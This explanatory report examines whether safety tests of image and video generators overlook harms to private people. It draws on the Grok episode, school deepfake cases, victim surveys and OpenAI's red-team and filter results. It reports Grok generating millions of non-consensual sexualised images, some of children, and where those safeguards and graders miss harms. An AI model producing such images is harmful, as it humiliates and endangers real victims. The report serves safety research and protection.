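# Do safety evaluations of image and video generators neglect harms to private people?

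## Who counts as a private person, and how can an image model harm one?

Image and video generators are AI systems that produce pictures or short clips from a written description, an existing photograph, or both. They can produce a likeness, meaning a recognisable depiction of a particular real person's face, body or voice, and place that person in a scene that never happened. The person may be a head of state or a film star, but could equally be a teacher, a colleague or a former partner. A developer who tests a system only on the faces of heads of state may not learn how it handles a teacher's face.

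### How a generator arrives at a real face

A text-to-image model turns a written request, or prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, so that it learns which words go with which objects, styles and faces. Many such models work by diffusion. In training, the developer adds random noise to images and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Other models, including the generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025, are autoregressive, which means they build the image piece by piece.

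Image editing starts from a photograph that the user uploads. The user asks for a change of background, clothing or style, and the system returns a new picture that keeps the rest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes edits that keep more of the original's details than before, and warns that the added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of identifiable people). Image-to-video models use a still photograph as the opening frame, or as a guide to someone's appearance, and generate video in which that person moves or speaks.

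Fine-tuning is extra training on a small, chosen set of pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who trains a finished model further on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. If the photographs show one woman instead, the model can put her into whatever setting a prompt describes. People do this mainly with open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where the developer cannot see the requests. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can check each request.

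These methods reproduce a real person's likeness in one of two ways. One is to put the person's name in the prompt, which works only if the training data included enough pictures of them. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many are enough in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* They took three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model whose training data is public, and chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians who appeared in that data anywhere from rarely to very often. For each person they generated 1,000 images from the name alone and used face-recognition software to score the resemblance to real photographs. Resemblance was close to zero for people with few training images and jumped once the count passed a threshold. For celebrities the threshold was 364 images in the two older versions and 527 in the newest; for politicians it was 234 and 369. When 15 volunteers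 rated a sample of the pictures by eye, their judgements matched the estimated threshold 82.5 per cent of the time.

Even with 706 training images of one woman, the model could not reproduce her likeness, probably because only six of them showed her alone. The models are also several generations old, and the numbers may differ for current commercial systems, whose developers do not publish their training data. But a pupil or a warehouse worker with a few dozen captioned photos online falls far below any of these figures, and a model given only their name will produce the face of a stranger. Web search may complicate this, because a system that can look people up need not have learned their faces in training. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the system can use live search results while it composes an image.

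The other route takes the likeness from photos instead of a name. The user supplies one reference photo or fine-tunes a model on several. This works for anyone because the model has learned from large face collections how to carry a face from one picture into another. *DreamBooth* (2022) needed three to five images and a round of fine-tuning. *Diff-PC* (2026) describes a class of methods that skip the fine-tuning and make a portrait of a given person in seconds, and *FaceSnap* (2026) does so from a single photograph. OpenAI listed both routes as risks when it launched its 2025 generator. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the model could often depict a public figure from text alone, and that without controls it could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them.

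If a user can only prompt a model with a name, the risk is confined to people with hundreds of pictures in the training data, but if the user can supply a photo, it extends to anyone whose photo somebody has. Using photos probably also changes who does the harm, because the people most likely to have pictures of a private person, and a reason to misuse them, are people who know her.

Some of this widening is visible in public. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable individuals, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. In a hand-labelled sample of about 2,000, 96 per cent depicted women. Most of the 35,000 came from one sharing site, where the uploaders had tagged them "Celebrity". Yet 1,165 also carried an Instagram tag, 504 a YouTube tag and 317 a tag for Twitch, the live-streaming site, and one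 subject had fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions mentioned training sets of as few as 20 pictures. The study could count only published models, and someone who fine-tunes a model on a neighbour has little reason to publish it, so the figures don't measure how often that happens.

### Public figures, private individuals and the people in between

In tests of image models, a public figure is someone so well known that a model may be able to depict them from their name alone. A private person is someone the public does not know and whom the model cannot depict from their name, such as a pupil, teacher or colleague.

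Courts have drawn a similar line for much longer, and for a reason that bears on fake images. In American law, defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials suing for defamation to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended this rule to public figures, then limited it in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, ran his photograph, called him a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter", and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. Although Gertz had some standing as a lawyer, author and lecturer, the Court treated him as a private person. It held that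 states may let private people recover damages on easier terms, provided that they require some fault on the publisher's part.

The Court gave two reasons. The first is that public people usually have much better access to "the channels of effective communication", so they can answer a lie when private people mostly cannot. The Court gave more weight to the second, that people who seek office or prominence accept closer scrutiny and private people do not. The justices recognized that a reply has limited power even for the famous, observing in a footnote that "the truth rarely catches up with a lie".

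Both reasons apply fairly easily to images. A president shown in a fake clip has a press office to deny it, and reporters who will check where he was that day. A pupil has neither, and the classmates who saw the clip may never see the denial. A politician has also invited comment and satire. That is a reason to let generators depict politicians, but it doesn't apply to the pupil. Defamation law is still an imperfect guide, because it sets out what a victim must prove after publication, whereas a developer has to decide whether to allow an image before it exists. Some images are also objectionable whoever is in them, famous or not.

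Social media companies have had to define the distinction in terms their moderators can apply. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines public figures as national and state officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. The policy protects everyone from derogatory sexualised images, including digitally altered ones. For private adults, Meta also removes other content that sexualises them and, if they report it themselves, any unwanted manipulated imagery. Minors get the most protection. A middle category, "limited scope" public figures, covers people whose fame comes only from activism or journalism, or who became famous against their will.

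Many people fall into that middle ground, and teachers are the standard example. Every parent in a town may know a teacher whom nobody outside it has heard of. Education Week (1994) counted four American states where courts had classed teachers as public officials and four where judges had found that they were not public figures. Illinois was in the first group, but an Illinois court later went the other way, and Student Press Law Center's *Illinois elementary teacher not a public figure* (1998) called teachers probably the hardest group for courts to place. The confusion has persisted. Minnesota's highest court did not rule until 2019 that a public school basketball coach is not a public official, according to *Public Official Figures and Controversies in Minnesota Defamation Law* (2020).

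Local officials raise the same difficulty. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Rosenblatt v. Baer*, a former manager of a county ski resort in New Hampshire sued a newspaper columnist, and in 1966 the Supreme Court sent the case back so that the trial court could decide what kind of plaintiff he was. Streamers and influencers with small audiences are a newer case. By Meta's million-follower test, the Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers is a private adult unless the news has covered her, yet someone labeled a model of her "Celebrity".

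A person's legal status also doesn't determine whether a model can depict them from their name alone. Meta treats a member of a state legislature as a public figure, but she may have too few captioned photographs online for any model to have learned her face. For testing purposes, she is then more like the teacher than the president, because a list of famous names may well omit her and anyone who wants a fake of her will start from a photo.

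### What the harm looks like

The most serious and best-known type is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual pictures of an identifiable person, real or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. For example, a man might alter his former partner's profile picture to make her appear naked and send it to her colleagues. A closely related type is sexualised images in which the person stays clothed. A stranger might take a woman's graduation photo and have a generator replace the gown with a bikini. Many users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, did roughly this to women's photographs in the winter of 2025–26.

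Images and videos can humiliate someone without being sexual. Workmates might make a clip in which a new employee wets himself during a meeting, and pass it round the office. People can also fabricate evidence of misconduct to damage someone's job or standing. For example, a parent in a dispute with a school might edit a picture of a teacher so that he seems to be drinking alcohol in the classroom. Impersonation is usually meant to deceive someone other than the person impersonated. A fraudster might animate a woman's holiday photo, add an imitation of her voice, and ask her father for money.

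An outsider can usually see what is wrong with a nude or sexualised picture. The other types are harder to spot, because the image may contain nothing that any rule forbids. A picture of a man with a glass of wine or a video of a woman talking to a camera looks harmless, but the picture can harm the man if he is a teacher and it falsely shows him in his classroom. The harm comes from showing a real person in a false scene to people who know them. Meta handles part of this problem by waiting for the private adult to complain. A generator can't do this, because the person in the photo is absent when the request arrives and usually knows nothing about it.

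### The vocabulary of testing

Developers look for such failures before and after release in a few standard ways. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system produce what its rules forbid. A test suite is a fixed set of requests, with or without images, that testers run on a system and score to compare versions. Developers often use red teaming to build test suites. For its 2025 generator, OpenAI had outside red teamers attack the system, then converted thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. Developers publish the results in a system card, which also describes the system's risks and safeguards. Google calls this a model card.

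Recall is the share of rule-breaking requests that the safeguards stop, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that they block. Suppose a test suite holds 100 requests that break the rules and 900 that do not. If the safeguards stop 90 of the 100 and block 45 of the 900, recall is 90 per cent and over-refusal is 5 per cent. If the developer makes the safeguards stricter so that they stop 96 of the 100, they may also block 135 harmless requests, which triples over-refusal to 15 per cent.

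Real systems have the same trade-off. In OpenAI's red-team test, 95.5 per cent of results were free of unsafe output when only the company's filters on prompts and finished images were in place. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised that to 97.1 per cent but lowered the share of legitimate requests that went through from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent.

Cards do not always state recall. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports three outcomes for its test prompts. For the main model, 77.0 per cent led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9 per cent, and 1.09 per cent led to an unsafe image being shown. If every blocked request broke the rules, the safeguards caught about 95 per cent of the unsafe cases. OpenAI wrote the prompts to be difficult, so the 1.09 per cent does not show how often ordinary users see such images.

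An average like this also depends on whom the test requests are about. If 95 of the 100 rule-breaking requests in the example concern celebrities and five concern private individuals, safeguards that stop 90 of the celebrity requests and none of the other five still have a recall of 90 per cent.

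## Who has been harmed so far, and how many of them were unknown?

In the largest documented case, most of the people pictured were probably unknown outside their own circles. For about two weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok sexualise millions of photographs. In a researcher's sample of the results, only about one picture in seventeen showed a public figure. Outsiders could count the pictures because posts on X are public. Evidence from elsewhere is thinner and comes from school cases, surveys of teenagers and catalogues of downloadable models, each of which misses some victims.

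### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies, which also owns X. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's website that let users generate adult content up to full nudity. Using Grok through its account on X was simpler and far more visible. A user replied to someone's post, mentioned the account and described the change they wanted to the photo, and the account posted the edited picture in the same thread.

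AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, gives a timeline of what followed. Requests to undress people increased throughout December, and on 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. Three days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December.

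Users needed no skill to make these requests. For *Grok Unleashed*, an AI Forensics study, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned the Grok account. At least a quarter of them asked for an image, and the most common words in those requests included "her", "bikini" and "clothing". More than 95 per cent of the posts were replies, and 97.5 per cent of those replies were to someone else's post. A typical user was therefore altering a picture that somebody else had posted. Most of the requesters seem to have been men. Fewer than a third had a profile picture that showed a face, and software classified 83 per cent of those faces as male.

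Bouchaud also describes a thread in which teenagers posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, such as a ballerina costume. Men then replied asking for sexual poses, a Nazi uniform or a grotesque caricature, and Grok produced all of them. A filter that checked only for nudity would have passed several of these pictures.

Three groups then tried to measure how much of Grok's output was sexual: Bouchaud, the New York Times team, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that studies online abuse. The Center drew a random sample and scaled it up to an estimated total of 4.6 million images.

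| | Images examined | What counted | Result | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, as judged by Google's Gemini model | 53 per cent | 2 per cent of images showed someone apparently 18 or younger; 30 images showed very young women or girls in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexual images of women, as judged by two AI models with some checks by hand | 41 per cent, or 1.8 million over nine days | No separate count |
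| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65 per cent, or about 3 million over eleven days | 101 images, or about 23,000 in total |

The percentages differ mainly because the definitions differ. The New York Times team counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. The Center also counted men and children and treated swimwear as sexual. All three relied on AI models to sort the pictures.

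The figure for children is the least certain of these. It comes from 101 pictures in a sample of 20,000, or 0.5 per cent. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the total, and nobody has measured the error in a model's age estimates, such as whether someone is 17 or 19. Bouchaud found 30 images in a sample of the same size, which would imply a much lower total, but his sample ended on 1 January and covered only the first two days of the surge. His 30 images include some of children who appeared to be under five.

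None of the three definitions includes consent, and some of the sexualised images may have been of people who asked for them or of invented characters. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), the public database entry for the episode, calls all 3 million non-consensual, which the measurements don't show. Bouchaud found that the requester was nearly always someone other than the poster. This suggests that a large majority of the images were non-consensual, but it's an inference from who replied to whom.

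Quick estimates made during the episode varied widely. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, had seen roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. About a week later, the independent researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the account for 24 hours and counted some 6,700 suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or more than 110 a minute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculated that the Center's total averages 190 a minute over its whole period. The methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but they do show how far a quick look at a stream of posts can undercount.

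### Who was in the pictures

Bouchaud used the Gemini model to check each of the 20,000 images for recognisable public figures. It found them in about 1,200 images, or 6 per cent. These images showed more than 350 public figures, a third of them politicians. He concluded that the overwhelming majority of the 20,000 images probably showed regular users or niche influencers.

That is the best available figure for the share of unknown people, and it has two weaknesses.

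The 6 per cent counts only the people Gemini recognised, and it may have missed a regional politician or a minor actress. It also covers all the images, not just the sexualised ones. The six people Grok depicted most often were all men (Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers), while four in five of the people in minimal attire were women. The share of public figures among those women could therefore be higher or lower than 6 per cent.

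Other accounts also describe both public and private people among the targets. Conger and colleagues found altered images of popular influencers, musicians and actresses, and of women who appeared to be everyday users. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) describes targets as prominent as a deputy prime minister. The Center's sample included a selfie that a child had taken before school. Indicator reported that Grok also put a bikini on the body of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January. She had been a private individual until news of her death made her famous against her will.

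All these figures count images. One woman may account for a single picture or for fifty, so they give no number of victims.

### Restrictions, regulators and courts

On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users. AI Forensics found that verified accounts had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and complained that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that on 14 January X announced technical measures that stopped the Grok account from altering photos to put real people in bikinis or similar clothes, including for paying users. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the company promised to block newly generated pictures of real people in such clothing only where the law forbids them.

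The measures partly worked. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. The New York Times team found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Center found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January. Grok's separate app and website remained open. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. As late as 20 January, users could still make sexualised images of individuals. A later section covers outside tests of the restrictions with photographs of consenting people.

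Governments responded unusually quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began an investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok at about the same time. California's attorney general followed on 14 January. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X later that month, and French prosecutors searched the company's Paris offices in early February.

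The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, but AI Forensics pointed out that the law did not cover Grok's own website and apps. Regulators therefore had the most power over the version of Grok on X, which xAI had already restricted.

An influencer who has a child with Musk was one of the early plaintiffs, suing xAI in New York in January. A woman with a few hundred followers could bring the same claim, but she would have to discover the image, pay a lawyer, and probably put up with more attention than the image had drawn.

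### Cases in schools

Pictures of pupils usually circulate in private chats, where researchers cannot sample them. The public learns of a case when police, a court or a parent discloses it.

In September 2023, families in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, found that boys had used a nudify app to turn photos from local girls' social media accounts into fake nudes. More than 20 girls came forward, the youngest aged 11. In July 2024 a youth court placed 15 pupils on probation for a year.

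In December 2024, prosecutors charged two boys from a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, over 347 fake nude pictures and videos of 60 girls and young women. The boys had allegedly used AI on photos from social media, the yearbook and screenshots of video calls. Someone had anonymously reported the images through a state hotline more than a year earlier, but the school did not call the police at the time.

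A Louisiana school's response to fake nudes of its pupils hurt one of the victims. *The rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools* (Hollingsworth, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the pictures of girls at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux spread in 2025 through Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after the recipient views them. The adults the girls asked for help could not find the pictures. One girl then attacked a boy she held responsible, and the school expelled her. Deputies eventually charged two boys.

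Teachers are targets as well. In August 2024, after South Korean journalists exposed Telegram groups that traded fake nudes of people from particular schools, a teachers' union asked its members and pupils for reports. More than 500 said they had been victims, including about 200 teachers. Korean police caught 682 suspects in deepfake sex-crime cases that year, four in five of them teenagers.

A teacher can also lose his job over a fake that isn't sexual. In January 2024, a recording in which a high-school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks spread in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school's athletic director had made it with a voice generator while the principal was investigating him. The principal went on leave and received threats. In 2025, the athletic director accepted a plea deal with a four-month jail sentence. This fake was only audio, but an image generator could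 produce the same kind of false evidence.

In all these cases the abuser had personal access to the victim or her photos, and the victim was unknown outside her school or town.

### What surveys of victims can show

Surveys avoid the bias of news coverage toward public figures, because almost all the teenagers they sample are private individuals. For the widest-ranging survey, UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT (a network of groups that campaign against the sexual exploitation of children) interviewed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17, and 1,000 parents or carers, in each of 11 countries. According to UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026), at least 1.2 million children in those countries reported that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

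The figure of 1.2 million children is an estimate. The researchers took the share of children who reported this in each national sample and applied it to the number of children in that country who use the internet. In the worst-affected countries the share was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. Sampling error alone means the true share in such a country could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 5 per cent. Where the share is lower, the national estimate may rest on a handful of children.

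Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online in the autumn of 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Six per cent said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes" of them. Thirteen per cent said they personally knew someone who had been a target while under 18. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, 10 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls reported being victims, but each of those groups had fewer than 150 members, and Thorn called for more research into the boys' answers.

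A year later Thorn put the same question to 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and 4 per cent said yes, down from 6 per cent of teenagers in the earlier survey. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) also reports that 7 per cent had seen a deepfake nude of another young person and that 13 per cent were not sure whether they had. The fall from 6 to 4 per cent is small enough to be chance. The fieldwork ended on 1 December 2025, weeks before the surge on X, so neither survey measures the effect of Grok. Thorn's question would have missed much of that effect anyway, because it asked only about nudes and not about pictures of girls in bikinis.

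These surveys can undercount or overcount. Thorn recruited minors through their parents, from panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, and it warns that children with severe experiences or restrictive homes may be less likely to take part. Some who take part will be too ashamed to answer truthfully, and others may report a rumour. The largest gap is probably the victims who do not know that the images exist. Education Week noted that 27 per cent of the young people who admitted making such images in Thorn's 2024 survey said they had kept them to themselves. But only about 2 per cent of the 1,200 respondents, some two dozen people, admitted making them, so the 27 per cent is six or seven people. Their answers show that unseen images exist but give almost no idea of how many.

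Surveys of schools question bystanders. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), an American non-profit, asked 1,316 pupils and 1,006 teachers whether they knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school. Forty per cent of the pupils and 29 per cent of the teachers did. These figures cover deepfakes of every kind, and one clip seen by a whole school can lead hundreds of people to answer yes. According to 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows*, among teachers who had heard of fake intimate images at their school, 43 per cent said the images showed a member of staff and 58 per cent said they showed pupils.

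In September 2024, Education Week's research centre surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders (Education Week, 2024). More than half were at least somewhat concerned that pupils would make deepfakes of classmates or staff, and 67 per cent believed that a deepfake had misled their pupils. Only 9 per cent said that one had misled them, a gap that may reflect the respondents' confidence more than their pupils' gullibility. The centre's newest survey found that many educators still know little about the risk, as Banerji (2026) described in November in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*. Staff who don't know what to look for will report fewer cases.

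All of these surveys concern young people and schools. They cannot show how often colleagues, neighbours or former partners do the same to adults.

### Why records of incidents favour the famous

Researchers often consult incident databases to learn which harms to test for. These databases collect reports of AI systems causing harm, largely from the news. In the OECD's database, the entry for Grok covers about 3 million images. A single fake video of a president would also be one entry, so anyone who compares the numbers of entries will treat the two as equally important.

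A private victim is also less likely to get an entry at all. A fake of a head of state is automatically news, and thousands of people can recognise that it is false, whereas a fake of a pupil becomes news only if someone reports it and a journalist takes an interest. Her family and school may have good reasons to keep quiet. In Thibodaux, the pictures disappeared from phones before adults could see them. In Lancaster, someone sent a written tip, but the police still heard nothing for months.

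Public archives have a similar bias because they collect what strangers want to see. Celebrities dominate the downloadable models that Hawkins and colleagues catalogued in *Deepfakes on Demand*, and under 6 per cent of those models carried a tag for Instagram, YouTube or Twitch. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. The forum, which closed in 2025, had rules that allowed only videos of celebrities.

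On X, where users could alter any photo they saw, Gemini recognised nobody in about 94 per cent of the images. The difference probably has more to do with where people share the images than with whom they want to harm, since someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs an audience of only perhaps thirty people.

News reports still help to show what kinds of harm occur. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ стал новым школьным оружием. 71% дипфейков связаны с сексуальным контентом* on a study of school deepfakes by the news site Cybernews, which linked 71 per cent of them to sexual content. That proportion may be too high, since sexual cases are the most likely to reach the police. Even so, more than a quarter of the deepfakes in the study were of some other kind.

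### Mainstream generators and nudify apps

The cases above involve two kinds of product, and safety evaluations can help with only one of them. Grok is a mainstream generator with a known developer that can test it, restrict it and answer to regulators. The boys in Almendralejo used a nudify app, which is sold to make fake nudes. Its makers have no reason to test whether it refuses to undress people, and better safety tests at OpenAI or Google would not have protected the girls.

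Nudify apps are easy to find. The young people who told Thorn they had made deepfake nudes said they got the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. In August 2026, CBS News' *AI "nudify" apps that can digitally undress any photo pose back-to-school risk* was still warning parents that the apps could be used on ordinary school photos. The people behind such tools understand that customers want images of their own acquaintances. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, quotes a post that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

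No survey described here separates mainstream generators from specialist nudifying tools, so the share of harm to private people that comes from systems developers evaluate is unknown. It was reasonable to guess that the share was small until the winter of 2025–26, when Grok produced more sexualised images in eleven days than Mr. Deepfakes had gathered videos over years (43,000). Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that earlier nudifying tools reached fewer people, were harder to use and were not part of a big platform. A mainstream product with weak safeguards can therefore produce such material on a larger scale than specialist services.

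Developers' safety evaluations may be relevant even to nudify apps, since some of these apps probably run on open models, which developers can test and train before release but can't control afterwards. Nudify apps only make fake nudes, so someone who wants a picture of a teacher drinking in class, or a video of a colleague wetting himself, needs a general-purpose generator. Developers' own tests matter most for harms of that kind.

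## What do developers' published safety evaluations test?

OpenAI's system cards for its image and video generators show how its tests changed as its products did. In 2023, it tested whether a generator would depict famous people. Since 2025, users have been able to upload photos of anyone, and OpenAI has tested for some of the resulting harms. But it has published very little evidence of how well it protects ordinary people. The best evidence, one row of figures in the 2025 system card for its video generator Sora 2, covers only sexual content.

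### From famous names to uploaded photos

OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in the autumn of 2023, made pictures from text alone. Its system card evaluated only a few specific harms, one of which was producing pictures of public figures. This choice suited the product because, given the names of pupils or warehouse workers, DALL-E 3 would have drawn strangers. A perfect score on a test with those names would not have shown that its safeguards worked.

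The tests stopped matching the product in March 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator that could edit photographs. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) concentrates on "marginal risks", meaning those that the new system added to the old ones, and lists image-to-image editing first. OpenAI therefore knew from the start that uploaded photos changed the problem, but its main red-team scores did not reflect this. Each score covers a whole set of conversations, so a reader cannot tell whether the system handled an uploaded photo of a colleague better or worse than a request naming a senator.

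### Sora 2 and sexual content that uses a likeness

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with matching sound, in September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists non-consensual use of likeness and misleading videos first among the model's new risks. To test its safety filters, OpenAI gathered thousands of hostile prompts through red teaming and sorted them by use and by policy. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to carry out every request, so that the test would contain plenty of unsafe videos. It then ran the filters over the frames, captions and audio transcripts, and measured how much of the unsafe content they stopped and how much of the harmless content they let through.

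| Category | Unsafe content stopped | Harmless content let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual videos that use nobody's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual videos that use a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violent or gory videos | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |

The second row is the strongest published evidence against the charge that developers neglect private people. OpenAI tested sexual videos of real people as a separate category and published the result. The filters missed 1.6 per cent of the unsafe videos with a likeness and about 4 per cent of those without one. They also let through a larger share of the harmless videos with a likeness. The filters may be more accurate on these videos because OpenAI applies extra classifiers to videos that feature real people,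 or the prompts in the likeness row may have been more blatant, which would make the videos easier to classify.

OpenAI measured these figures at the final output stage, after the video had been generated, so they leave out whatever the checks on prompts would have stopped earlier.

OpenAI does not explain whose likeness the test used. When Sora 2 launched, it would not generate public figures from text, and it rejected uploaded images that showed a realistic person. The only real people it allowed were those who had agreed to appear through a consent feature, which a later section describes. If the test followed these rules, many of its videos probably showed consenting testers or staff, nearly all of them unknown to the public, and the row measures how the filters treat private individuals. If the prompts mostly named celebrities, whom a helpful-only model might well depict, the row mostly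 measures how the filters treat celebrities. The published result does not show which kind of test OpenAI ran.

No other row mentions likeness. OpenAI's rules for Sora forbid users to threaten, harass, defame or impersonate other people, and its red teamers tested the policies on likeness and on the safety of young people. The table has a score for political persuasion but none for any of these harms. A clip in which a new employee wets himself would break the rule against harassment, but the card gives no figure for how often the filters would stop such a clip.

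OpenAI offers a partial explanation. It accepts that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and that classifiers cannot easily detect it, so for such cases it relies on provenance, meaning marks that show where a video came from. Videos downloaded from Sora carry a visible moving watermark and embedded metadata. These would help a teacher falsely shown drinking in a classroom, because the head of the school could see that the clip was synthetic. They would do little for the new employee, whose workmates know the clip is fake and share it anyway.

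### One score for 3,112 prompts

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, which it released in April 2026, on 3,112 prompts that it had written to elicit rule-breaking images across all its safety categories. An automated grader judged every image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 images, or 22 per cent, broke the rules.

OpenAI next checked which of the 685 images its safeguards would have caught. The image filter caught 598. The prompt filter caught 529, including 60 that the image filter had missed. Together they caught 658, a recall of 96.1 per cent, and missed 27.

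The 60 images that only the prompt filter caught matter for private people because the user's prompt may be the only sign that a picture is harmful, as with the teacher and his glass of wine. OpenAI does not report what these images showed, so they may have had nothing to do with real people.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before generating an image. This mode turned more of the hostile prompts into harmless images than the ordinary mode did, so OpenAI had to run the prompts again to collect enough rule-breaking images to measure the safeguards. The grader found that 464 of the final 6,944 images (6.7 per cent) broke the rules. The safeguards caught 406 of those, a recall of 87.5 per cent. They missed one in eight, compared with one in 25 in the ordinary mode.

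OpenAI's measure of "safe output" counts an image as safe if it broke no rule or if the safeguards caught it. The score was 99.1 per cent in the ordinary mode and 99.2 per cent in thinking mode. These similar scores do not show that, in thinking mode, a potential victim's protection depends more on the model's own judgement of the request than on the filters. The model can judge well only if something in the request indicates that the picture will hurt someone.

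The same limit applies to the grader. If it does not flag the picture of the teacher and his wine, the picture counts as safe and raises the score. OpenAI does not state whether its grader receives the user's prompt and the original photo as well as the finished image. A test suite could therefore contain many requests to humiliate or frame private people and still report almost no failures on them, because the grader counts only the harms it detects.

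OpenAI writes in the same card that it has moved from "taxonomy-matching", or checking whether an image fits a listed category, towards judging the real risk of harm. That could help private people, because the harms they suffer often fit no category. But it also makes images harder to grade, because the grader must now estimate how an image would affect somebody it has no information about.

The April card reports no results by category or by who was in the picture. Neither it nor its successor gives a figure for over-refusal. People often upload photos of friends and relatives for harmless reasons, and a system that refused every such photo would score very well on a test made up entirely of hostile prompts.

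### Results by policy, with real people under "Other"

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, went further and split the results into nine policy areas. The table below gives the figures for Sunburst, one of the product's two versions (the other is Flare). The last column is calculated from OpenAI's percentages and assumes that every request the safeguards blocked would otherwise have produced a rule-breaking image.

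| Policy area | Unsafe image shown | Rule-breaking requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 94% |
| Non-violent and violent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 1.64% | 94% |

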